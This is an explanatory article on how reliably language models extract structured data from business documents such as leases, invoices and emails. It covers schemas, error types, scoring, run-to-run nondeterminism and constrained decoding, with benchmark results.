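# Reliability of language model output in business: extracting data from free-form text, and where deployments succeed

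## What is data extraction, and what would make its output reliable?

Data extraction, or information extraction, is the task of finding stated facts in a document and writing them into named fields that other software can use. The document might be a contract, an invoice, a medical note or an email, and the fields are usually in a database or an accounting system. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, companies have increasingly used large language models for this work. These are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce new text in response to a request. Companies also use them to answer customers, write code and draft documents, but extraction allows less variation in the output, because a field such as an invoice total has only one correct value.

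Researchers worked on data extraction for decades before language models existed. *MUCking In, or Fifty Years in Information Extraction* (Grishman, 2025) gives the example of a short passage in which Fred Flintstone becomes chief technology officer of a bank, marries, and then becomes chief executive of another firm. The extracted table lists his jobs but leaves out the marriage, because the task covers only a predefined set of facts. *Information Extraction, Automatic* (2004) likewise defines extraction as serving a "pre-specified precise information need". In a company, that need comes from the business process. *Deep Learning based Key Information Extraction from Business Documents* (Rombach and Fettke, 2024), a review of 130 extraction methods, points out that a purchasing process determines in advance which amounts and reference numbers matter, and that all the documents from one purchase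 typically carry the same order number.

A schema is a formal list of the fields to extract. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) explain in *ExtractBench* that each field usually has a name, a type such as number or date, and a description in ordinary language, and that one schema serves every document of the same kind, so a single invoice schema covers all vendors. (They work for LlamaIndex, which sells an extraction product and tests it in the same paper.) Schemas are generally written in JSON Schema, a standard for describing records in JSON, a plain-text format that programs use to exchange data. When a document has no value for a field, the correct output is null, which explicitly marks the value as absent. A deposit of 0 means that the tenant pays no deposit, whereas null means that the lease contains no deposit clause.

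### One clause, two annual rents

Suppose a commercial lease has the clause "base rent is $12,500 a month, rising 3% on each 1 July", and the schema has a field called annual_rent. Twelve months at the starting rate come to $150,000. A calendar year that opens at that rate has six months at $12,500 and six at $12,875, which come to $152,250. A broker quoting the rent would probably want the first figure, and an accountant forecasting the year's cash would probably want the second. Software that reads the lease better still can't determine which one the field means, so someone has to write down a definition, for example "twelve times the monthly base rent in force on the start date".

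Such gaps are common. Chiticariu, Li and Reiss (2013), in *Rule-based Information Extraction is Dead! Long Live Rule-based Information Extraction Systems!*, observed that even "product" and "revenue" vary widely in meaning between companies. Zhang and colleagues encountered the problem while preparing reference answers for their benchmark. They had several extraction systems fill in the same fields and sorted the disagreements by cause. Where more than one reading was defensible, they attributed the disagreement to the schema and rewrote the field's description, adding format requirements, hints about location and warnings about similar-looking values. They counted a disagreement as a model failure only where a single reading was defensible. A company testing an extraction product would benefit from sorting its results the same way, since otherwise it would blame the software for mistakes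 caused by the specification.

### Why new layouts broke the older methods

Until recently people did most of this work by hand, reading each document and typing the values into a system. Where errors mattered, two people typed the same form independently and a third settled the differences, a practice called double entry. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. Single entry got 0.29% of fields wrong and double entry 0.14%, while people who pulled data out of medical records got 6.57% wrong. The underlying studies counted errors in different ways, and the rates for medical records ran from 0.7% to nearly 28%, so the pooled figure is rough. But it is more than twenty times the rate for single entry, which suggests that most of the difficulty lies in reading the source and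 deciding what counts as the answer, rather than in typing it.

Early automation extracted data without interpreting the text. Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012), in *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms*, describe a template as a map of the document that shows where each field lies. The software captures whatever is in each marked area. Rules are a little more flexible. *Attend, Copy, Parse* (2018) gives the example of an invoice total, which is typically a decimal number to the right of the word "total". A programmer can write that rule as a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, but it finds nothing if the next supplier prints "amount due" or puts the figure underneath.

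Commercial products nevertheless relied on rules for a long time. Chiticariu and colleagues at IBM, which sold rule-based products itself, found that such products were the largest group on the market in 2013, although only six of the 177 research papers they examined relied on rules alone. One reason rules lasted in commercial products was that an engineer could find the rule behind an error and change it.

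Trained extractors replaced hand-written patterns with statistical ones. People supply the correct values for many sample documents, and a model learns which words, positions and neighbouring phrases go with each field. Palm, Winther and Laws (2017), in *CloudScan*, built two such extractors for the invoicing company Tradeshift and tested them on a collection of 326,471 invoices, treating each sender as a separate layout. They scored eight fields on F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. On invoices from senders seen in training, the simpler extractor scored 0.887 and the other, a neural network, scored 0.891. On invoices from new senders, they scored 0.788 and 0.840. Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, cite a steeper drop for a trained classifier on Spanish electricity bills,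 from 91.9% correct answers on familiar layouts to 67.2% on an unfamiliar one.

Businesses keep receiving documents in new layouts. *VRDU* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) notes that large firms take on new vendors every year, and that a model that has memorised existing vendors' invoices is likely to fail on a new vendor's. *Business Document Information Extraction* (Skalický, Šimsa and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Rossum, another seller of extraction software, says that thousands of invoice templates are in circulation and that vendors often adjust them.

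Language models are appealing largely because they need no training on a particular layout. Gómez and Sánchez gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-small three sample bills with one style of layout, then tested them on bills in a quite different style. The models' answers were right 95.2% and 91.5% of the time, respectively. The bills were synthetic and did not include the layout that had defeated the older classifier, so the results show that unfamiliar layouts matter less to a language model, but not how much less. Older methods are still useful in some settings. *Hybrid OCR-LLM Framework for Enterprise-Scale Document Information Extraction Under Copy-heavy Task* (2025) points to organisations that process millions of near-identical utility bills, identity cards or customs forms. Rules are fast for this work, and their brittleness matters little as long as the form stays the same.

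### How a language model produces a value

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the text so far (the instructions, the lease, and any output it has already produced), the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end. The temperature setting flattens or sharpens the probabilities, top-k limits the choice to the k most probable tokens, and top-p limits it to the most probable tokens that together reach a probability of p. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token. If the output has reached annual_rent and a number must follow, the token "150" might have a probability of 0.6 and "152" a probability of 0.3. The procedure is the same whether the digits copy the lease, follow from correct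 arithmetic or correspond to nothing in the document.

### Four ways to fail

Output has an invalid structure when a program cannot load it or when it does not fit the schema. For example, a stray comma can prevent it from loading, and the text "about $150,000" does not fit a field that takes a number. The receiving software normally rejects such a record, so the error is noticed.

The other failures can occur even in a valid record. An omission leaves out a value that the document contains, so annual_rent is null or missing from the record. A hallucination is a value that the document does not contain, such as a security deposit of $12,500 for a lease with no deposit clause. A wrong value misreports a fact that the document contains, for example by giving annual_rent as $12,500 or dating a rent rise 1 June.

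*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four classes. (This benchmark is from the company Contextual AI and is unrelated to LlamaIndex's benchmark of the same name.) Its scoring distinguishes between a value, an explicit null and a field that is absent from the output, because hallucination feeds false information into other systems, while omission loses true information. Most of the distinctions are older than language models. Chinchor's *MUC-3 Evaluation Metrics* describes the scoring for a 1991 competition in which programs filled in templates from news reports of terrorist attacks, and it already separates incorrect, missing and "spurious" answers.

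### From errors to scores

Two standard measures summarise these counts. Precision is the share of the values the system writes that are correct. Recall is the share of the values in the documents that the system gets right. Suppose a batch of leases contains 100 values and the system writes 95. Ninety are correct, three are wrong values for facts that the leases contain, and two are hallucinations, which leaves seven omissions. Precision is 90/95, or 94.7%, and recall is 90/100, or 90%. The wrong values lower both measures, the hallucinations lower only precision, and the omissions lower only recall.

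F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), and lies closer to the lower of the two. Here it is 92.3%. A single figure makes systems easy to rank, but it can hide the kind of error a buyer cares about. When Gómez and Sánchez gave Mistral-small one sample bill, it reached 100% recall but only 90.3% precision. They take this as a sign that the model was filling in fields for which the bill had no value. Its F1 was still 94.9%, but a company that pays bills without human review might prefer a system that leaves more fields empty.

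Scoring rules also differ. Under the 1991 rules, a field correctly left blank did not count toward the score, while Zhang and colleagues give credit for it. Their rule gives the same output a higher score on a form with many blank fields, so F1 figures from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

Field accuracy, the share of individual values that are correct, is also misleading, because a business usually acts on whole documents and one wrong field can be enough to make it pay the wrong amount. If each field is correct with probability p, and errors are independent across fields, a document with n fields has no errors with probability pⁿ. The table shows this probability for documents with 20, 100 and 369 fields, the last being the size of the largest schema in Contextual AI's benchmark.

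| Field accuracy | Error-free documents, 20 fields | 100 fields | 369 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | practically none |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 69% |

A system would need a field accuracy of about 99.95% to leave 99% of the 20-field documents free of errors. Careful human typists' errors also add up across fields, though on a smaller scale. Paulsen and colleagues found eight errors when staff entered the check boxes of 398 patient questionnaires once, which amounts to 0.04% of the data fields and two errors for every hundred questionnaires.

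Errors in different fields are often not independent, because a bad scan can spoil a dozen fields at once and a misunderstood table can spoil every row. If 100 documents have 20 fields each and 95% of the fields are correct, 100 values are wrong. Those errors could all fall in five documents, leaving the other 95 error-free, or they could fall one per document, leaving none error-free. The 36% in the table assumes independence and lies between these extremes, and clustering raises the real share. Clustering also affects how well a company can pick out the documents that a person needs to check. A company therefore has to measure document accuracy on its own documents, because it cannot calculate it from a vendor's field accuracy.

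### Accuracy, consistency and traceability

A business process may need consistency as well as high document accuracy. Consistency means that the same document and schema give the same output on every run. A consistent system can still be wrong. Gómez and Sánchez ran Gemini 1.5 Pro at 19 combinations of temperature, top-k and top-p. Setting the temperature to 0, which removes the randomness from the choice of token, had almost no effect on accuracy. That setting, which they recommend for reproducible output, gave an F1 of 78.0%, and the other 18 combinations gave between 78.0% and 78.6%.

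Output can also be inconsistent even when each answer is defensible. If annual_rent is undefined, a system might return $150,000 for the example lease in one run and $152,250 in the next, and a reviewer could reasonably approve either. A landlord with 400 such leases could then see total rent change by as much as $900,000 between two reports even though no lease had changed.

Traceability means that a person can find the source of a value. Grounding provides this by linking each extracted value to its place in the document, such as a page or a box drawn around the words. Skalický and colleagues note that the location is typically not crucial to the software that uses the value next, but is vital wherever people validate the results. Without it, a reviewer has to search the whole lease to check one number. Traceability matters more with a language model than it did with rules, because an engineer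 has no rule to look up when a value is wrong. An auditor who queries a rent figure may want all three properties: the right amount, the same amount the system gave last quarter for the same lease and period, and the clause that supports it.

The choice of fields affects all of this, as in the lease example. The figure $150,000 appears nowhere in the document, so it can at best be linked to the monthly rent, and the reviewer has to redo the multiplication. A schema with fields for the monthly rent, the percentage rise and the date of the rise would tie each value to words on the page. A few lines of ordinary code could then compute the annual figure under whichever definition the company had chosen.

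## Why is a chat interface a poor tool for precise extraction?

The quickest way to get a rent figure out of the example lease is to paste the lease into a chat window and ask for the annual rent. The reply might give $150,000, paid in twelve installments of $12,500, with a 3% increase every July. An accountant who needed the calendar-year total of $152,250 would get the wrong figure, and the reply would not mention that "annual rent" has a second meaning.

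Unlike the accountant, software that loads records into a database cannot ask which twelve months the figure covers. It relies on a data contract, an agreement made in advance about which fields a record has, what they mean and what form their values take. A schema specifies most of that contract. The table shows what the contract might require for the lease and what a chat reply might contain instead.

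| Requirement | In the record | In a chat reply |
|---|---|---|
| A typed field | annual_rent is the number 150000 | "roughly $150,000 a year" |
| A closed list of allowed values | payment_frequency is monthly, quarterly or annual | "in advance, on the first of the month" |
| A rule for missing data | deposit is null, because the lease has no deposit clause | "deposits are usually one or two months' rent" |
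| A fixed definition | Twelve times the monthly base rent in force on the start date | Whichever reading of "annual" the model happens to use |
| The same answer on every run | 150000 today and next quarter | $150,000 today, perhaps $152,250 next quarter |
| A pointer to the source | The page and clause that give the $12,500 | "according to the lease" |

Ordinary code can close some of these gaps. It can strip the dollar sign from "$150,000" and, if the user asked the model to quote the clause, search the lease for the quoted words. Missing data is harder to handle because the code has to write something in the field even when the reply contains no answer. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes this problem in tests at IBM, where AI agents (models that can operate other software) had to label compliance alerts "escalate", "dismiss" or "investigate". When the program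 that read their output found none of these labels, it recorded "investigate", and the logs do not distinguish these defaults from the agents' own decisions. Lease software that recorded a deposit of 0 whenever it found no deposit in the reply would have the same flaw.

### Habits that suit conversation

Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it to hold a conversation, using sample conversations and ratings of its replies. These ratings tend to favour full, well-explained answers, whereas extraction requires only the value, or a blank if the text doesn't contain one.

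A chat model may surround the data it extracts with commentary. For *LLMStructBench*, a benchmark of extraction from emails, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) had to write code to cut the JSON out of replies that contained other text. Newer models aren't necessarily terser. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Opus 5, the model's replies are longer by default than its predecessor's, and developers who want short replies should ask for them explicitly.

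Guessing does more damage than commentary because the output looks normal. Asking how large the deposit is implies that there is one, and a model might answer $12,500 because a deposit of one month's rent is common. The risk remains when the prompt lists the fields, as with the electricity bills for which Mistral-small apparently filled in missing values. An instruction to return null for missing values should help, but someone has to write and test it.

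A model may also refuse a request. Claude Opus 5 has safety classifiers that screen requests for cybersecurity risks, so a company that extracts data from reports of hacking incidents might trigger them by accident. A chat window shows the refusal as ordinary text, whereas software that uses the model through its API (the interface for other programs) receives a code that marks the reply as a refusal and can send the document to another model.

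These habits are useful to a person exploring a single document. A solicitor who asks whether the rent could rise twice in the first year benefits from an explanation and a mention of a related clause, and can check both against the lease. Nobody could have defined a field for that question in advance, and the next question will depend on the answer. Chat is also a good way to prepare a schema, since asking about a few leases would soon show that "annual rent" needs a definition. It becomes a poor tool when someone uses it to fill a spreadsheet with answers from 400 leases.

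### How much does the prompt matter?

A user can put much of the data contract in the chat prompt by pasting the schema, the definition of annual_rent and a rule for blanks along with the lease. LLMStructBench indicates how much this helps.

Tenckhoff and colleagues compared 22 open models, which anyone can download and run, with OpenAI's GPT-4o on turning office emails into JSON records. They used 995 emails, 199 of each of five kinds, including IT support tickets, sick-leave requests and equipment loans. GPT-4o had written the emails from complete records, and the researchers then checked them by hand, correcting or removing those that did not match their records.

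The researchers varied whether the prompt included the schema and an example record. They also varied whether the software running the model left the output free, required JSON of any shape, or required JSON that fitted the schema. The software can enforce a format by blocking tokens that would break it. The table gives totals for the 22 open models. Each row covers 21,890 replies, one from each model for each email.

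| Schema and example in the prompt | Required output | Fully correct records | Wrong or extra values | Missing fields or values | Failed replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any JSON | 2,271 | 45,951 | 28,797 | 726 |
| No | JSON that fits the schema | 6,129 | 28,903 | 1,242 | 135 |
| Yes | No requirement | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 |
| Yes | Any JSON | 6,800 | 15,792 | 13,506 | 445 |
| Yes | JSON that fits the schema | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 |

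Putting a schema and an example in the prompt, with no control over the output, gave the most fully correct records, 36% of the total, and a chat user can do the same. Requiring JSON without describing the fields gave 10%, but the models then had no way of knowing the field names, so the difference mostly reflects the value of specifying the fields. The study did not compare different wordings of the same instructions.

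Chat users would also have had more outright failures. With free output, 7% of replies contained no usable record, largely because Microsoft's small Phi3 models did poorly with this kind of prompt. When the software also enforced the schema, only 18 replies failed. A person can ask again after a failure, but a program that processes thousands of emails overnight needs code to detect the failure and retry.

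Tenckhoff and colleagues conclude that the choice of prompting strategy matters more than the size of the model. That is clearly true of the decision to supply a schema. It is also true of some weak models when software enforces the schema as well. Phi3, with 3.8 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), got almost none of the 995 records fully right when its output was unconstrained, but 298 when the schema was enforced. Enforcement lowered the result for a stronger model, the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, from 433 records to 364.

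Once the models had a schema and an example, the choice of model mattered at least as much as the remaining differences in strategy. The document score is the share of fully correct records, reduced slightly for failures. With free output, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.52 among open models with at least 7 billion parameters. Size was a poor guide to these scores. Gemma3, with 12 billion parameters, scored 0.49, while Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, scored 0.45. A company choosing a system would have to test models and prompts together.

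GPT-4o and the best open model, Gemma3 with 27 billion parameters, each got only about 52% of records fully right, even though both had an F1 of 0.96. Nearly all their imperfect records contained at least one wrong value. Strict scoring partly explains the low share of perfect records. For example, an accurate description of the problem in a support ticket does not count as a perfect match if it uses different words, whereas F1 gives partial credit for similar text. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 perform.

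The benchmark is easier than real work in one respect, because the emails should contain every value the schema asks for. It therefore hardly tests whether a model leaves a field blank when it should. (The sample loan email printed in the paper has no borrower ID, although the schema has a field for one, so a few gaps may have survived the checking.)

Small changes to a prompt can alter the output, and the output can vary even when the prompt stays the same. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, at a temperature of 0, the share of distinct outputs from GPT-4o-mini was 0.57 with altered prompts and 0.24 with identical ones. These are differences in text, which may or may not be errors.

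### Why identical requests can give different answers

The simplest cause is sampling, the random choice among probable tokens. With the earlier probabilities of 0.6 for "150" and 0.3 for "152", and the remaining 0.1 for another token, about three runs in ten will produce $152,250 at a temperature of 1. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, giving 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which rescale to 78%, 20% and 2%. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of "150" approaches 100%.

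Setting the temperature to 0 was standard advice for extraction, but some newer models do not allow it. Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that changes temperature, top-p or top-k from the default. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally do not accept these settings either, according to a developer's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Where a temperature of 0 is allowed, it does not guarantee identical output. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *GYROval* (2026), results at that setting "will not be fully deterministic".

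In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab reports sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at a temperature of 0 and getting 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

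The cause is that computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,230 when added from left to right, because each 4 is rounded away. If the computer adds the two 4s first, the result is 1,240. A language model performs an enormous number of these additions to compute each token's probability.

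Servers process requests from many users in batches, and for speed they divide up the additions differently depending on the batch size, which varies with how busy the service is. The same lease sent at 9 a.m. and at midnight can therefore produce slightly different probabilities. When two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one the model picks, and all the later text builds on that choice. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, cites findings that accuracy can vary by a few points between runs at fixed settings, especially in reasoning models, whose long reasoning gives an early difference more room to grow.

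Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. The rewritten operations were slower, and in a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. A company that runs an open model on its own machines could accept the slowdown, but it would also have to keep its hardware the same, because *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors also affect the output. Customers of a hosted model depend on the provider for both the rewritten operations and consistent hardware.

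In extraction, the effect is probably concentrated in particular fields. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation in token probabilities was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between about 0.2 and 0.8. A model copying "12,500" from the lease should assign each token a probability near 1, but it may split the probability much more evenly between "150" and "152" as the start of annual_rent. At a temperature of 0, rounding is unlikely to reverse a lead of 0.6 to 0.3, but it could easily reverse one of 0.451 to 0.449. Defining annual_rent in writing should make the output more consistent as well as more accurate, because it removes the near-tie.

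### How often repeated runs agree

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) measured this variation on financial tasks in *LLM Output Drift*. Five models answered questions about banks' annual reports, wrote client messages as JSON, and turned questions into database queries. The researchers ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times, 480 runs in all, and counted two outputs as identical only if every character matched. The table shows the share of identical outputs at temperature 0.

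| Model | Questions about reports | JSON messages | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 88% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that regulated work calls for small models, and that inconsistency is inherent in the design of large ones. Both work for IBM, which makes Granite. Their evidence is weak. Comparing five models from different families, on different services, cannot isolate the effect of size, and 16 matches out of 16 are compatible with a true rate as low as 81%. Thinking Machines Lab also got perfect consistency from a much larger model by changing only the server's code. The differences between tasks are more informative. Apart from GPT-OSS-120B, the models were at least as consistent on the JSON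 and database tasks as on the questions about reports, and usually more so.

Khatchadourian has since tested agents on made-up compliance alerts and data problems. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, every repeat gave the same recorded decision in 64% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the task. For *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran similar cases three times each on GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 in July 2026. On average, 95% and 94% of the repeats matched the most common decision for their case. This measure is more lenient, and implies that all three repeats agreed in roughly 85% of cases, perhaps somewhat more. The newer models therefore still gave inconsistent decisions in a noticeable share of cases, although choosing how to handle an alert leaves more room for judgement than copying a rent. In a more tightly specified task, where every case required the same four lookups,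 two small models running locally gave identical output in all eight repeats of every case that Khatchadourian could score.

The number of repeats and the method of comparison both affect these figures. Khatchadourian gives the example of a system that returns one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs only 43%. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) cites an argument for comparing runs by meaning instead of by exact text. This is easy for extraction, because code can treat "$150,000" and "150000.00" as the same number. A company could run its 400 leases through the system several times and compare the values field by field.

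## How does constrained decoding guarantee the format, and what does it leave unguaranteed?

A model prompted to use a particular format may still produce something else. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking, at each generation step, every token that would break the format. In the email benchmark, it almost eliminated failed replies, but many records still contained wrong values because the method constrains only the format.

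### From schema to token mask

Software called a grammar engine first compiles the schema into rules that determine, for any unfinished output, which tokens can come next. Generation then repeats four steps:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as it would without a constraint.
2. The engine finds the tokens that the rules permit at this point.
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero. This step is called masking.
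4. The software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, picks a token and moves to the next position.

Suppose payment_frequency must be "monthly", "quarterly" or "annual". After the opening quotation mark, the engine permits "month" and "quarter" but blocks "week". Because tokens are often fragments of words, it also has to look ahead. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) states that a token is valid only if some complete, valid output is still reachable after it. If the output so far is "mon", the engine blocks "day", because no value on the list starts with "monday". It permits the end token only when the record is complete, so any output that ends normally fits the rules.

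Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, express the masked probability of a token s_t at position t in a form equivalent to this:

P_C(s_t) = P(s_t) · 1[s_t allowed] / Z_t

Here P(s_t) is the model's own probability for the token. The term 1[s_t allowed] is 1 if the rules permit the token and 0 if they do not. Z_t is the total probability of all the permitted tokens, and dividing by it rescales their probabilities.

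Suppose a currency field accepts only USD or EUR, and each code is a single token. The model gives USD a probability of 0.50 and EUR 0.05, and spreads the other 0.45 over forbidden strings such as "dollars" and "US$". The total probability of the allowed codes, Z_t, is then 0.55, and masking raises USD to 0.50/0.55, or about 0.91. A company would want this result, because most of the model's uncertainty was about how to write the currency rather than which currency it was.

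Suppose the lease states no currency, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.80 to null, 0.15 to USD and 0.05 to EUR. If the schema allows null, masking changes nothing. If the schema forbids null, Z_t falls to 0.20, so the probability of USD rises to 0.15/0.20 = 0.75 and that of EUR to 0.25. The record will then contain a hallucination whichever token the software picks. The constraint causes this error, since the model would otherwise have returned null four times out of five. The receiving software cannot distinguish this "USD" from one stated in the lease.

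For a whole answer, the masked probability is the model's original probability divided by every Z_t along the way. No Z_t is greater than 1, so masking can never make a permitted answer less likely. Nguyen and colleagues use this to prove that masking does not lower expected accuracy if the prompt and any preceding reasoning stay the same. Their proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer, which is the assumption that fails when null is correct and forbidden. (Whether asking for a format lowers accuracy in practice is a separate dispute.)

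### How engines made masking fast

A simple engine would test every token in the vocabulary at every step. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that means 50,257 tests for each token generated. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) avoids this by treating the format as a finite-state machine, a set of numbered states with rules for moving between them. In the paper's example, the format is a decimal number and the vocabulary has only five tokens, "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, every token except "A" is permitted. If the model picks ".2", the number already has its one decimal point, so only "42" and "1" can follow. Willard and Louf's software works out the permitted tokens for each state in advance and only looks them up during generation. They released it as Outlines, an open-source library that is still in use.

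Unlike a finite-state machine, a context-free grammar can handle unlimited nesting, such as lease clauses that contain sub-clauses that contain further sub-clauses. It can do this because the software that applies it tracks which brackets are still open. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives this as a reason for compiling schemas into context-free grammars.

XGrammar, another open-source engine, uses such grammars too. It sorts tokens in advance into those that are always valid at a given point, those that never are, and a small remainder that it must check during generation. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version for AI agents, which may need a different format for every request. On tests with agents' tool calls, the old version took more than a second to compile a grammar and the new one took about 10 milliseconds. Generation took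 at most 6% longer than with no constraint. The developers have built the new engine into SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running open models, so a company that runs its own model can enforce a schema with little slowdown.

Constraints can save time. When the schema leaves only one possible continuation, such as the name of the next required field, the software can insert the text without running the model, as the Guidance engine does. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) timed Guidance at 6.4 milliseconds per token on one set of schemas, compared with 15.4 for the same model without constraints and 30.3 for Outlines, another constrained decoding engine.

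### What the providers offer

OpenAI first introduced JSON mode, in 2023, which ensures that output is valid JSON but does not enforce a schema. The record {"rent": "about $150,000"} would pass, even though software expecting a number called annual_rent could not use it. OpenAI added schema enforcement in August 2024. It reports that, on its own benchmark of complicated schemas, a version of GPT-4o trained to follow schemas matched them 93% of the time, and constrained decoding raised this to 100%. In its current documentation, *Structured outputs*, OpenAI recommends schema enforcement over JSON mode wherever a model supports it.

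Anthropic released a test version of its own mode in November 2025 and made it generally available in February 2026, according to *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). Google already had a mode based on a different schema format. *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announced support for JSON Schema in all of Google's current models, including null values, numeric limits and recursive schemas, in which a field can contain further copies of the same structure.

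All three providers accept only part of JSON Schema. The table draws on OpenAI's documentation, Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, and Google's announcement and documentation.

| Feature | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields with no value | Every field is required, but may allow null | Optional fields or null | At most 24 optional fields, and 16 that allow more than one type, such as text or null |
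| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recursive schemas | Yes | Yes | No |
| Size limits | 5,000 fields and 10 levels of nesting | Very large or deeply nested schemas may fail | An unpublished limit on the compiled grammar, and 180 seconds to compile it |

Google's limit on schema size is vague. In *Please document allowed schema complexity*, a post on Google's forum, a developer complained of having to find the limit by trial and error. Companies that reach a model through another host may face further limits. Databricks, according to its *Structured outputs* page, allows at most 64 keys in a schema and does not enforce the schema's limits on length.

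### Why support is partial

Some schema features are easy to write but slow to compile. A 200-character limit on a text field takes one line, but a simple engine needs a separate state for every possible length to enforce it. Li and colleagues found a way to merge most of these states, which cut the average preparation time across about 11,000 schemas from 535 milliseconds to about 5.

Optional fields also require a lot of computation. A record with 24 of them can contain 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, different combinations of fields. An engine need not list every combination, but Anthropic warns that each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar, and that fields with several possible types are especially demanding. Gemini has a similar constraint. *Known limitations*, a set of developer's notes, records an error message that a schema has "too many states for serving". Providers have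 good reason to reject schemas that need too much computation, because their servers handle schemas from many customers.

JSONSchemaBench measures how much of JSON Schema each engine supports. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas, mostly from public code and software configuration files, and defined three kinds of coverage. An engine has declared coverage of a schema if it accepts the schema without an error, and empirical coverage if its output in the test also fits the schema. It has true coverage if it permits every valid output and blocks every invalid one, which no finite test can establish. The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, and it estimates how far a user can trust an engine that has accepted a schema.

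They ran each schema once on the open engines, using a small Llama model at a temperature of 0, with a limit of 40 seconds each for compilation and generation. The table shows results for schemas from the code-sharing site GitHub. "Easy" schemas have 10 to 30 fields, and "hard" ones have 100 to 500.

| System | Easy: accepted | Easy: valid output | Hard: accepted | Hard: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
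| Guidance | 90% | 86% | 60% | 41% |
| Llama.cpp | 85% | 75% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 91% | 79% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 86% | 59% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 29% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini | 8% | 7% | Under 1% | Not reported |
| Llama with no engine | 100% | 65% | 100% | 13% |

OpenAI's service rejected most schemas but nearly always followed those it accepted. XGrammar accepted far more but often failed to enforce them. On a separate official test suite with 45 categories of schema features, XGrammar let through invalid output in 38 categories and Guidance in one. Guidance failed to compile at least one schema in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar. Rejection is easier to manage because the company learns about it before processing any documents. If an engine silently ignores part of a schema, the company may not find out until the bad data causes trouble, unless its own code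 checks every record. Many of Outlines' failures were timeouts, because it sometimes took up to ten minutes to process features such as limits on list length.

The Guidance project publishes the benchmark, so it has an interest in the ranking. OpenAI's low acceptance rate also overstates the difficulty for a company that designs its own schema, because most of these schemas were written for other purposes and many presumably broke simple rules, such as the one that makes every field required. The figures date from January 2025, before Google's expansion, Anthropic's launch and the new XGrammar. Support was still incomplete a year later, when Ferguson and colleagues found that all three providers' modes rejected a résumé schema with only 31 fields.

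### What a valid record can still get wrong

The engine builds its rules from the schema and has no access to the lease. It can require annual_rent to be a number, but it can't check whether that number should be $150,000 or $15,000. Willard and Louf's demonstration contains an error of this kind. They asked GPT-2 for the year Noam Chomsky was born. Without a constraint, it generated the answer that he was born "in about 1895", near Paris. When they required a four-digit year beginning with 19, it generated 1952, which fits the format but is wrong, since Chomsky was born in 1928.

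Masking can also corrupt a value that the model would otherwise have gotten right. Geng and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a model that would write "89,000" where the format forbids commas. With the comma blocked, it might write "890000" instead of "89000". A worse error could occur in a JSON record with more fields to come, where a comma is legal because it separates fields. A model that started to write a rent of "12,500" could record 12. Ordinary code could have removed the comma from an unconstrained reply.

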